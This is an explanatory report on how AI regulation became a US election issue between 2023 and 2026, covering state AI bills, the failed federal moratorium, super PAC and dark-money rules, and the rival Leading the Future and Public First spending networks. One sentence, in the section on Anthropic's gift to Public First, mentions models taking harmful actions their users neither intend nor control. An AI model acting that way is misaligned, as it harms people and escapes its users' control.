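# AI as a Political Issue and the Rise of AI Industry Election Spending

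## How AI entered American elections and how outside groups spend

Artificial intelligence became an issue in American election campaigns between 2023 and 2026. Candidates argued over AI safety, jobs, children's use of chatbots and the data centers that run the systems. In those years AI companies, their executives and their investors began paying for campaign advertising through groups legally separate from any candidate. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that groups devoted to AI had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections. Two rival networks spent most of that money. Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national law, while Public First supports AI safeguards and the right of states to pass their own.

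Both networks relied largely on a legal framework that dates from 2010 and on tactics the cryptocurrency industry had tested in 2024. The dispute was new, and it began over whether Congress or the states should write the rules for AI.

### From ChatGPT to the statehouses

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Within months Congress was holding hearings on AI. At the best known, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. That autumn the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held closed-door forums with executives, researchers and union leaders, and President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. None of this produced a general federal law on AI, and President Trump revoked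 Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

State legislatures moved faster, and some of their bills dealt directly with elections. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a faked version of Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. Many states passed laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated audio or video. Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending.

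California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, split the AI industry. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for amendments and then said that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security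 while smaller models caused harm.

The veto settled little, because other states had their own bills. New York's legislature passed one on the same subject, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more pending by that July. The definition of "AI law" varies in such counts, and most bills die in committee. Still, a company that had just beaten one bill in Sacramento could see that it would have to fight similar bills in many other states.

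### Preemption and the 99–1 vote

The industry responded by seeking preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state one, so Congress can override the rules of all fifty states with a single sentence, even if it puts no federal rule in their place.

In 2024 Tennessee, home to much of the country-music business, passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people against unauthorized AI copies of their voices. A singer can sue over a cloned song, and the law also covers companies that distribute tools made mainly for such cloning. A federal ban on enforcing state AI laws could leave the act in place but without effect. Singers would then have to rely on federal protection against voice cloning, which Congress had not passed in 2025.

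In 2025 Congress came close to stopping states from enforcing most AI laws. In May the House approved President Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause that barred enforcement for ten years. The Senate's version instead made the ban a condition of federal money. The original Senate text, released on 5 June, tied it to $500 million in new broadband funds, according to Reason. States that kept enforcing AI laws would have risked money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), and Tennessee's laws on deepfakes and on AI in education could have been among those affected. A state could have refused the money and kept its laws, but few states turn down broadband funds. Duffy, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda bill*, treated the condition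 as equivalent to a ban that would have kept states from enforcing many rules on sexual and political deepfakes for a decade.

The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents were more numerous and came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists among them state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first negotiated a compromise with the moratorium's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, that would have shortened it from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during an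 all-night voting session. Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported.

Not all of the 99 senators who voted to strip the clause opposed preemption. Cruz, for example, voted to strip it once the compromise had failed and the outcome was clear. But the companies lost badly even though the White House and the Republican leadership of the relevant committee supported them and the clause was in a must-pass bill. Lobbying had not been enough, and seven weeks later some of the same people turned to elections.

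### The limits, and the two rulings that opened a way around them

Federal law strictly limits contributions to candidates. For 2025–2026, an individual may give a campaign up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes campaign finance reports. The primary, in which voters choose a party's nominee, and the general election count separately, so the usual maximum is $7,000. Corporations may not contribute to candidates at all. An investor who wanted to spend $50 million on congressional races could not do so through direct contributions, even by giving the legal maximum to every candidate in the country.

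Two court decisions in early 2010 created the alternative. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations. These expenditures pay for messages that expressly support or oppose a candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. The government may limit political money to prevent corruption, but the majority held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", as quoted by the FEC. The Court left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and the disclosure rules.

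Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government has no grounds for limiting gifts to groups that only spend independently. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can the gifts that fund it. According to the FEC's history of the case, a lower court had earlier judged that the nominally independent groups of the 2004 election, many of them close to the parties, were well placed to sell access to politicians. Whether such gifts can corrupt is still the central disagreement about this kind of money. Even a candidate who never discusses an advertisement with its sponsor will know who paid for it, and so will the candidate's colleagues.

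The two rulings led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The FEC soon confirmed that corporations could give to super PACs too. Public Citizen, which campaigns against such spending, reports in *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) that super PACs received $461.5 million in corporate money for the 2024 elections and, by June, $517.5 million for the 2026 elections.

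On 30 June 2026, during the election campaign, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that political parties may spend without limit in coordination with their candidates. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) described the decision as overturning a key restriction. Donations to parties are still capped, at $44,300 a year for an individual giving to a national committee's main account. Super PACs have no such cap, so they remain the natural choice for very large donations.

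### Following a dollar

Super PACs are fairly transparent because they must register with the FEC and identify anyone who gives more than $200. A donor who wants to stay anonymous can give to a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" non-profit named after a section of the tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit and may also campaign, as long as campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). It gives the IRS information about its substantial donors, but the public generally does not learn who they are.

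Suppose a technology executive gives one dollar to Citizens for Tomorrow, an invented 501(c)(4) non-profit. No public record connects the executive with the gift. The non-profit gives the dollar to a super PAC, which reports it to the FEC and lists Citizens for Tomorrow as the donor. The super PAC pays the dollar to an advertising firm, which buys part of a television spot attacking a House candidate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), once the super PAC's spending on that race reaches $10,000, it must report the spending by the end of the second day after the spot first airs. The report shows the amount, the firm, the candidate and whether the spot supported or opposed the candidate. In the final weeks before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline shortens to one day.

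The viewer sees the super PAC's name at the end of the ad. A reporter who searches the FEC's website can trace the money back to Citizens for Tomorrow, but no further. Political spending whose original donors are not publicly disclosed is called dark money. This route is common. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* reports that, from January 2025 through June 2026, dark money groups gave $197.7 million to the allied super PACs, four in all, that lead each party's effort to win the House and Senate.

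The non-profit could also skip the super PAC and buy the spot itself. It would then report the spending quarterly, and within 24 or 48 hours for larger purchases, as the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* lays out. It would have to name donors who gave to influence elections, but not those who gave to its general budget.

A 501(c)(4) may spend some of its money on elections, but the limit is unclear. The IRS has at times suggested a limit of just under half, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom Path v. IRS)*. The center itself advocates a much stricter rule. In the fall of 2025, a federal district court in Washington found the agency's tests unconstitutionally vague and asked for new ones, which left the limit unsettled in the middle of the campaign.

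Even a super PAC that takes no money from non-profits can delay revealing its donors. It must report its spending within days, but it reports its donors on a slower schedule, so a donation made in the last three weeks before a primary may not become public until after the vote.

### Why safe-seat primaries are cheap

Most House districts lean so heavily toward one party that its nominee is nearly certain to win in November, so the primary effectively decides who holds the seat. These primaries attract outside groups for several reasons. Far fewer people vote in primaries, roughly a fifth of eligible voters nationwide in midterm years, so each vote a group moves counts for more. Voters also can't choose by party when all the candidates belong to the same one, and a few weeks of television may be most of what they learn about the candidates. Outside groups also face less competition for attention,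 because the big party super PACs save their money for seats that could change hands.

Winning a safe seat brings the same single vote in the House as winning a marginal one, and the member is likely to keep the seat for longer.

Outside spending on an election is inexpensive only when no rival group spends against it. In 2026 the two AI networks spent $21.3 million, more than many Senate candidates raise, supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan district, according to FEC records reviewed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

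### Fairshake, the template

In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry showed how businesses with a grievance could use super PACs. Crypto companies wanted friendlier federal rules and thought regulators, especially the Securities and Exchange Commission, were treating them unfairly. The exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz were the largest funders of the super PAC Fairshake and its two sister committees, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. The Washington Times (2024) described their aim as more about helping allies and removing foes than about which party ran the House.

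Moore (2024) calculated in *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* that the three committees had put $120 million into the elections by late September 2024, more than any outside group except the main super PACs for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. For the whole election, White counted $132.9 million across 67 seats, with a median of $817,000 per seat.

Fairshake began with primaries, spending more than $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for an open Senate seat in California. The advertisements did not mention crypto, and Porter finished third. BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto's Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024) lists $2 million in spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York and $1.4 million against Representative Cori Bush of Missouri, both left-wing Democrats who lost their primaries. Fairshake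 should get only a small share of the credit for those defeats, since pro-Israel groups spent several times as much on the same two races. Fairshake's network also spent $3.4 million to help John Curtis beat Trent Staggs for the Republican Senate nomination in Utah, where the party's nominee was likely to win in November.

The main target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized the industry for years. Defend American Jobs spent about $40.1 million to elect Brown's Republican opponent, the car dealer and blockchain entrepreneur Bernie Moreno. That was 30 percent of the network's 2024 spending, for one of 67 seats. Moreno won, and Common Dreams reported that a Fairshake spokesman took credit.

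Crypto money may have contributed to Brown's defeat, but he lost mostly because Ohio favored Republicans. Trump carried the state by about 11 points on the same day, while Brown ran well ahead of the Democratic presidential ticket and lost by fewer than four. Still, other senators weighing a vote on crypto could not rule out that the money had made the difference.

The network attacked one Democrat in Ohio but spent about $10 million each to help two others, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, win close Senate races. It spent much of the rest in smaller amounts on candidates of both parties who were likely to win anyway. Fairshake could claim afterward that about nine in ten of the candidates it backed had won.

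That figure is very weak evidence of the money's power, because a group can reach 90 percent by choosing favorites, and every safe incumbent on the list raises the average. White makes the same point about the tech industry's safe bets in 2026, arguing that they buy or reward loyalty and raise the win rate. Still, the spending was not irrational, because it left the industry with grateful members of Congress in both parties and a frightening example in Ohio.

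Sledge describes Fairshake's method as raising a huge amount of money, then using it to punish opponents and reward actual or potential allies in either party. Leading the Future adopted almost all of this method when it launched in August 2025, with separate committees for Democratic and Republican races. Andreessen Horowitz was again among the largest funders, and Fairshake's chief spokesman, Josh Vlasto, was one of the new group's two leaders.

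## The case for light regulation under one national law

Leading the Future's founders wanted Congress to write one set of rules for AI and stop the states from adding their own. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, summarizes the belief as the view that AI means abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should preempt the states. Few people who hold this view say AI needs no rules. At the launch, the group's leaders objected to a patchwork of state laws but said they supported sensible guardrails, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025).

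The case rests on four claims of unequal strength: differing state laws are expensive to follow, they hurt small firms most, a slower American industry helps China, and existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do.

### Fifty rulebooks

A company that sells software for screening job applicants faces different rules in different places. New York City lets an employer use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Illinois requires employers to tell people when AI plays a part in a hiring decision. Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, required an impact assessment, a written account of how the system might discriminate. Each law defines the software it covers differently. The company can build a version for each place, or it can build one that satisfies the strictest rule and sell it everywhere. If it sells one version everywhere, one legislature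 has in effect written the rule for the whole country, including for people who had no vote in electing it.

In *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future argues that state rules overlap and sometimes conflict, while AI systems "inherently operate across state lines". The group had joined a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity that asked Congress to preempt only certain state AI laws, and only temporarily.

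Critics reply that the usual count of state bills greatly exaggerates the burden. Many of the bills that pass place no burden on AI developers, because they punish people who make sexual deepfakes or set rules for how state agencies buy software. Companies already comply with insurance and employment laws that differ across the fifty states. States also copy one another. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, which California had adopted that September as a narrower successor to SB 1047.

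Supporters of preemption can fairly answer that no state has promised to keep copying its neighbors, and that a company planning a product for 2028 has to guess what several legislatures will do before then. But this argument is more about uncertainty than cost, and uncertainty is much harder to measure. The burden is real for companies like the one that sells hiring software, but the number of bills is a poor measure of its size.

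### Small firms

Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so a rule that treats all companies alike favors larger ones. A $100,000 audit is negligible for OpenAI but may be a tenth of what a new company has raised. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has campaigned on this point under the slogan "Little Tech". It has an obvious interest in doing so because it makes its money from young companies, but the economic argument is sound.

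But the safety laws the industry fought hardest exempt small firms. SB 1047 had a $100 million threshold for training costs, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A ten-person company that builds its product on another company's model falls outside both. Opponents reply that start-ups depend on models that large developers release for anyone to download, and that developers will stop releasing them if they are liable for what strangers do with them. That was a reasonable worry about SB 1047, which let the state sue over catastrophes, but it is a weak objection to SB 53, which mainly requires a company to publish its safety plan and report serious incidents.

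Small firms have a better complaint about laws on hiring and lending, which impose duties on whoever uses the software. But Colorado excused employers with fewer than 50 workers from several of those duties. And the first candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a law aimed at the largest developers.

### China

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, present light regulation as crucial to economic security and to the race against China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Supporters of the 2025 moratorium made a similar argument. "We're in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, told The Texas Tribune (2025). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*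 (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's argument that 50 regulatory regimes would slow development, which would give China an edge.

The argument about competition with China holds only if state laws slow American developers noticeably and the delay is long enough to change their position against Chinese rivals. The second condition is doubtful, because American companies' advantages lie mainly in chips, capital and skilled people, and a disclosure rule in California takes away none of these. China also regulates its own companies, which since August 2023 have had to register chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public.

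Defenders of preemption can reply that Chinese companies follow one national rulebook, while American companies may soon have to follow dozens. But that is an argument for uniformity, which a strict national law would provide as well as a light one. Competition with China is a serious reason not to burden the development of the most advanced models, but it is hardly a reason to override Tennessee's law on cloned voices.

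### What existing law already covers

Fraud and employment discrimination are illegal whether or not they involve AI. Andreessen Horowitz therefore concludes that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development.

The courts have given this claim some support. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge let her product liability claims go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia didn't need an AI statute to get that far, but she could sue only after her son had died, and the settlement set no standard for other chatbots. Safety advocates want duties that apply before a model's release because a lawsuit would do little good after an attack with a biological weapon.

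The "existing law" in this argument is largely state law, since states write most of the rules on negligence, defective products and consumer protection. A broad preemption clause could therefore remove the remedies that supposedly make new laws unnecessary. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, describes the framework the network seeks as one that would override stronger state rules on consumer protection and liability. The House text of the moratorium did spare general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but not the laws that states wrote specifically for AI because the general ones seemed inadequate. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would have undone a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and that it would be two years before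 the legislature could act again.

### What the single law would contain

Leading the Future wants federal AI law to be a ceiling, so that states could not add to what Congress decides. The federal minimum wage, by contrast, is a floor, and states may require employers to pay more.

It is less clear what rules Congress should set under that ceiling. Moffatt and Vlasto speak of "a national regulatory framework" that creates American jobs and protects users, families and communities, which could describe almost any bill. NOTUS (2026) calls the phrase a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing AI legislation. Build American AI, the network's non-profit, has been more specific. Common Dreams reported that it opposed state-level regulation and urged Congress to adopt the framework that the White House published in March 2026. That framework would keep states from regulating AI development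 but leave them their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and it proposed no new federal regulator. Much of the rest was vague. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told The Daily Signal that the framework was "kind of open-ended" on purpose, to leave room for what conservative activists had been asking for.

Andreessen Horowitz published its own outline in December 2025, which included federal protections for children and a national standard for what developers must disclose about their models. Supporters of this position would therefore accept some federal rules, but they would not let states go further, and they have shown little interest in requiring government approval before a company releases a model.

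Brad Littlejohn, a conservative writer on technology policy, thinks the talk of one national standard was empty from the start. He complains in *Fighting for a Better Future* that Congress "didn't have any positive proposal" in 2025 for regulating AI itself and merely promised to do so later. The March framework partly addresses his complaint, but it was a set of recommendations, and a company that has won relief from state laws has no strong reason to hurry Congress along.

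### Who holds the position

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's leaders are the main private backers. Fortune (2025) reported that both companies had supported the moratorium before Leading the Future existed. Their interests overlap because Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, donated to the super PACs, but the company is not among the disclosed donors. Brockman has said his political giving reflects support for policies that "advance American innovation" (CNN, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, 2026).

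The Trump administration holds much the same view. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told his advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios to recommend preemptive legislation. The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* reported that some conservatives objected, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri.

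Ted Cruz has been the most active Republican advocate of this position in Congress. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, both parties' Senate leaders were also open to a federal law overriding state AI laws in 2026, though Republican John Thune warned that senators were concerned about states' rights and Democrat Chuck Schumer saw little time left for a bill. Other supporters are hard to identify. Leading the Future has spent money on dozens of candidates in both parties, but candidates cannot refuse independent expenditures, and some of those it helped may have had no firm view on preemption.

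### How Leading the Future began

Leading the Future grew out of talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had earlier helped launch Fairshake. The group registered on 15 August 2025 and announced itself later that month with more than $100 million in promised support. Fortune reported that it planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

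Its two leaders came from opposite parties. Vlasto had been Schumer's press secretary and later chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt ran the digital side of Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Former employees of that firm run or advise several other campaigns against AI laws, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

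The main committee, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes it to American Mission, which spends it on Republicans, and Think Big, which spends it on Democrats. A voter in a Democratic primary sees an advertisement from a group that supports only Democrats, and must check FEC reports to learn that the same donors also fund support for Republicans elsewhere. The network added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, in October 2026 to support candidates who favor data centers.

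Unlike these groups, Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), so it does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its task as advertising for the industry's legislative program, especially federal rather than state regulation. The group has also paid for online campaigns.

The donors that the super PACs have disclosed are few:

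| Date | Donor | Committee | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz (half each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz) | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
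| Late 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises, company of the investor Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |

These gifts total $75.85 million, nearly 99 percent of it from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders. Some reports credit the $25 million August gift to Andreessen Horowitz, and others credit the same gift to its founders. Citation Needed puts the total at $80.8 million, apparently because it counts a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big as new money.

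### Why $125 million became $50.8 million

At the end of January 2026, the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the amount raised at $50.8 million. Both figures can be right because they cover different organizations.

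The lower figure comes from FEC filings and matches the contributions to the three super PACs that existed in 2025: $50.1 million to the main committee, $500,000 to Think Big and $250,000 to American Mission. (Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) gives $50.3 million for the main committee because it includes about $210,000 in bank interest.) The higher figure also includes the network's non-profits, as NOTUS explained. Gifts to Build American AI are not reported to the FEC, so the public cannot trace about $74 million to donors.

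Some of the $74 million was probably promised but not yet paid. The super PACs held $49.6 million of the $70 million in cash, which left roughly $20 million with the non-profits. If all $74 million had arrived, the non-profits would have had to spend more than $50 million within a few months, and Build American AI had only begun advertising that fall. In April 2026 the network announced a total to date of more than $140 million, about $15 million above the January figure, even though Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million in February alone. The most likely explanation is that the network had already counted part of that gift in 2025.

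NOTUS also reported that the main committee paid $5 million to Build American AI. This conflicts with the committee's filing, which shows that it paid out $11 million by the end of 2025, with $10 million going to other political committees, about $539,000 to running costs and $500,000 to other purposes.

During 2026 most of the disclosed money went to the party arms. The main committee sent each of them $5 million in the first quarter and another $10 million in the second, leaving it with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It also gave $3 million to a committee for state elections in Florida. By the end of the campaign, Citation Needed counted $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million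 in cash in August 2026. That part of the network, which does not disclose its donors, therefore had more money that month than the super PACs reported spending on candidates in the whole campaign.

### The White House objects

The administration agreed with Leading the Future about policy but disliked the group because it had launched without consulting the White House, planned to help Democrats, and had a leader who had worked for Schumer. In October 2025 a White House official told NBC News that any group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing, and that its donors "should think twice about getting on the wrong side of Trump world".

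Andreessen and Brockman were odd people to threaten because, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* pointed out, they were also major financial backers of Trump. But the president had a concern that the donors did not share. A company that wants a preemption law needs votes from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but a president whose party holds a narrow House majority cares first about keeping it.

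The network did little to endanger that majority. Half of its spending supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats, according to Citation Needed's count. The remaining 22 percent, about $8.2 million, opposed Bores in a Democratic primary, which another Democrat would win if he lost. The network spent nothing against Republicans. Its largest sums for Democrats went to districts the party could expect to win anyway, such as Ritchie Torres's in the Bronx.

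The president's allies nevertheless started their own group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend $100 million and had Sacks's backing. It intended to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose candidates. Like Build American AI, it is a 501(c)(4).

### Meta's groups in the states

Meta put its money into state elections. Many states allow the corporate gifts to candidates that federal law forbids, and state legislators write the laws that the industry wants Congress to override. Meta names four political organizations that it uses for this purpose: American Technology Excellence Project, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics that year.

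That is a large sum for state legislative races, many of which cost less than a House primary. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic firm, lead American Technology Excellence Project, which works with both parties. Baker said the country needed state legislators who would not cede the future of technology to "global adversaries", according to Quartz (2025). Forge the Future supports Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats, the same split by party that Fairshake uses in federal races.

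The two strategies complement each other. Meta will have allies in the legislatures that write AI rules if Congress does not preempt state AI laws, though the legislators it spent money on will have less to decide if Congress does. The company says that it expects nothing in return for its contributions and, on the same page, that it supports candidates whose positions are consistent with its business interests.

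### Alliance for a Better Future

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group with money to spend on AI, did not want light regulation. It grew out of a Signal chat group that Littlejohn and other conservatives had used in 2025 to fight the moratorium. Its founders chose the slogan "no preemption without protection". They would let Congress override state AI laws only to the extent that it passed its own strong protections for families, workers and communities. Until then, they wanted states to legislate, for example to keep children away from AI companions.

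The group launched on 23 March 2026. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that its coalition included the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and that it planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused tech companies of spending millions to win "regulatory and legal amnesty". But she also called the White House framework "an excellent start" in The Daily Signal, so the group's dispute with Build American AI was partly over how much protection Congress should offer in exchange for preemption.

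The group's name appeared again that autumn in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which lists spending by an Alliance for a Better Future on Republican Senate candidates: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa. It also bought an advertisement for Roger Marshall in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Gage classes the group as an ally of Leading the Future. That is nearly the opposite of what the March coalition said it stood for, so two organizations may share the name. If there is only one, it may have decided that a Republican Senate mattered more than its quarrel with the industry. Collins, after all, had helped lead the fight against the moratorium in 2025.

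## The case for stronger AI safety rules and the groups that fund it

Supporters of stronger rules also want a federal AI law, but they disagree with Leading the Future about what it should contain and what states should be allowed to do until it passes. They argue first that competition discourages caution. A developer that spends three extra months checking whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon loses customers to faster rivals. If it skips the checks and the model contributes to an attack, most of the loss falls on people who never bought the product, and a court can't take more from the company than the company owns. The model's price therefore leaves out much of its risk.

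Anthropic (2026) described two dangers when it announced its first gift to Public First in February. People already misuse models for cyberattacks and may later misuse them for weapons, and models can take harmful actions that their users neither intend nor control. Anthropic's best example was its own Claude Mythos Preview, announced that spring, which found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders so they could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. No American law would have stopped a less careful company from selling an equally capable model to anyone.

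Anthropic held its model back without any such law, so an opponent could argue that reputation and the fear of lawsuits may be enough. But one company's caution is weak evidence for that, since a single careless developer could do the damage. The harder problem for supporters of stronger rules is that nobody knows how likely the worst cases are, or therefore how much delay they justify.

### What Public First asks for

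Public First wants the companies that build the most powerful models to show the public how they manage the risks. It wants rules aimed at what it considers the nearest dangers, AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also supports export controls on advanced chips and, in Anthropic's summary, opposes preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

The position on preemption is therefore conditional, much like the conservative slogan "no preemption without protection". Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes the condition as a strong federal standard. Supporters want states to go first partly to keep bargaining power. AI companies have a reason to want a federal law while California and New York can enforce their own, and they would lose that reason if Congress overrode the states before agreeing on a replacement. This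 is a better argument than the claim that states are good at regulating AI, because judging whether a model could help design a pathogen takes scientists with access to classified information, and few state agencies employ any.

Supporters of stronger safety rules use export controls to make their own argument about China. Leading the Future warns that state rules could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Public First responds that the federal government can protect that lead by blocking the sale to China of the chips that the best models depend on. The controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and critics say they push China to build its own industry faster. But they would slow Chinese developers far more directly than repealing a New York disclosure law would speed up American ones.

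By July Anthropic wanted more than transparency, which it called "insufficient" on its own when it announced its second gift (Anthropic, 2026). It said developers should have to test models that pose a catastrophic risk, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. It also wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine violators and eventually slow or block the release of a dangerous model. These demands went well beyond the priorities the company had listed for Public First in February.

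Opponents had long warned that disclosure laws were a first step toward government approval of models, and the July statement partly supports that warning. Anthropic's explanation is that the models had improved quickly in the meantime.

### Insurance for candidates

The fourth part of the case concerns elections. Shortly before the primary in which Leading the Future was trying to defeat him, Bores (2026) asked in The Nation whether anyone who wants a say in how AI affects children, jobs and the environment must now face "political destruction". State legislators can avoid that risk by working on one of the dozens of other subjects open to them.

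Safety advocates describe their election spending as a kind of insurance for officials who support AI rules. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," Brad Carson, one of Public First's founders, promised in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The network has to spend heavily for that promise to be believable. By 1 December 2026, its Democratic arm had spent $15.03 million of its $18.49 million in independent expenditures on Bores, who lost, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

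Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that Anthropic helped start the fight by supporting one state law after another, which provoked Leading the Future. His account of events is plausible, but it is less convincing as a criticism, because supporting a bill is ordinary politics and the other side chose to respond with a $100 million election fund.

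Protecting candidates against one group of AI investors and executives also requires rich donors. A candidate who accepts this protection will owe something to another such group, whether or not the candidate and the donors ever speak.

### Public First and its money

Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and his co-founder, Chris Stewart, is a former Republican congressman from Utah. They formed Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026 they announced plans to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties in state and federal races.

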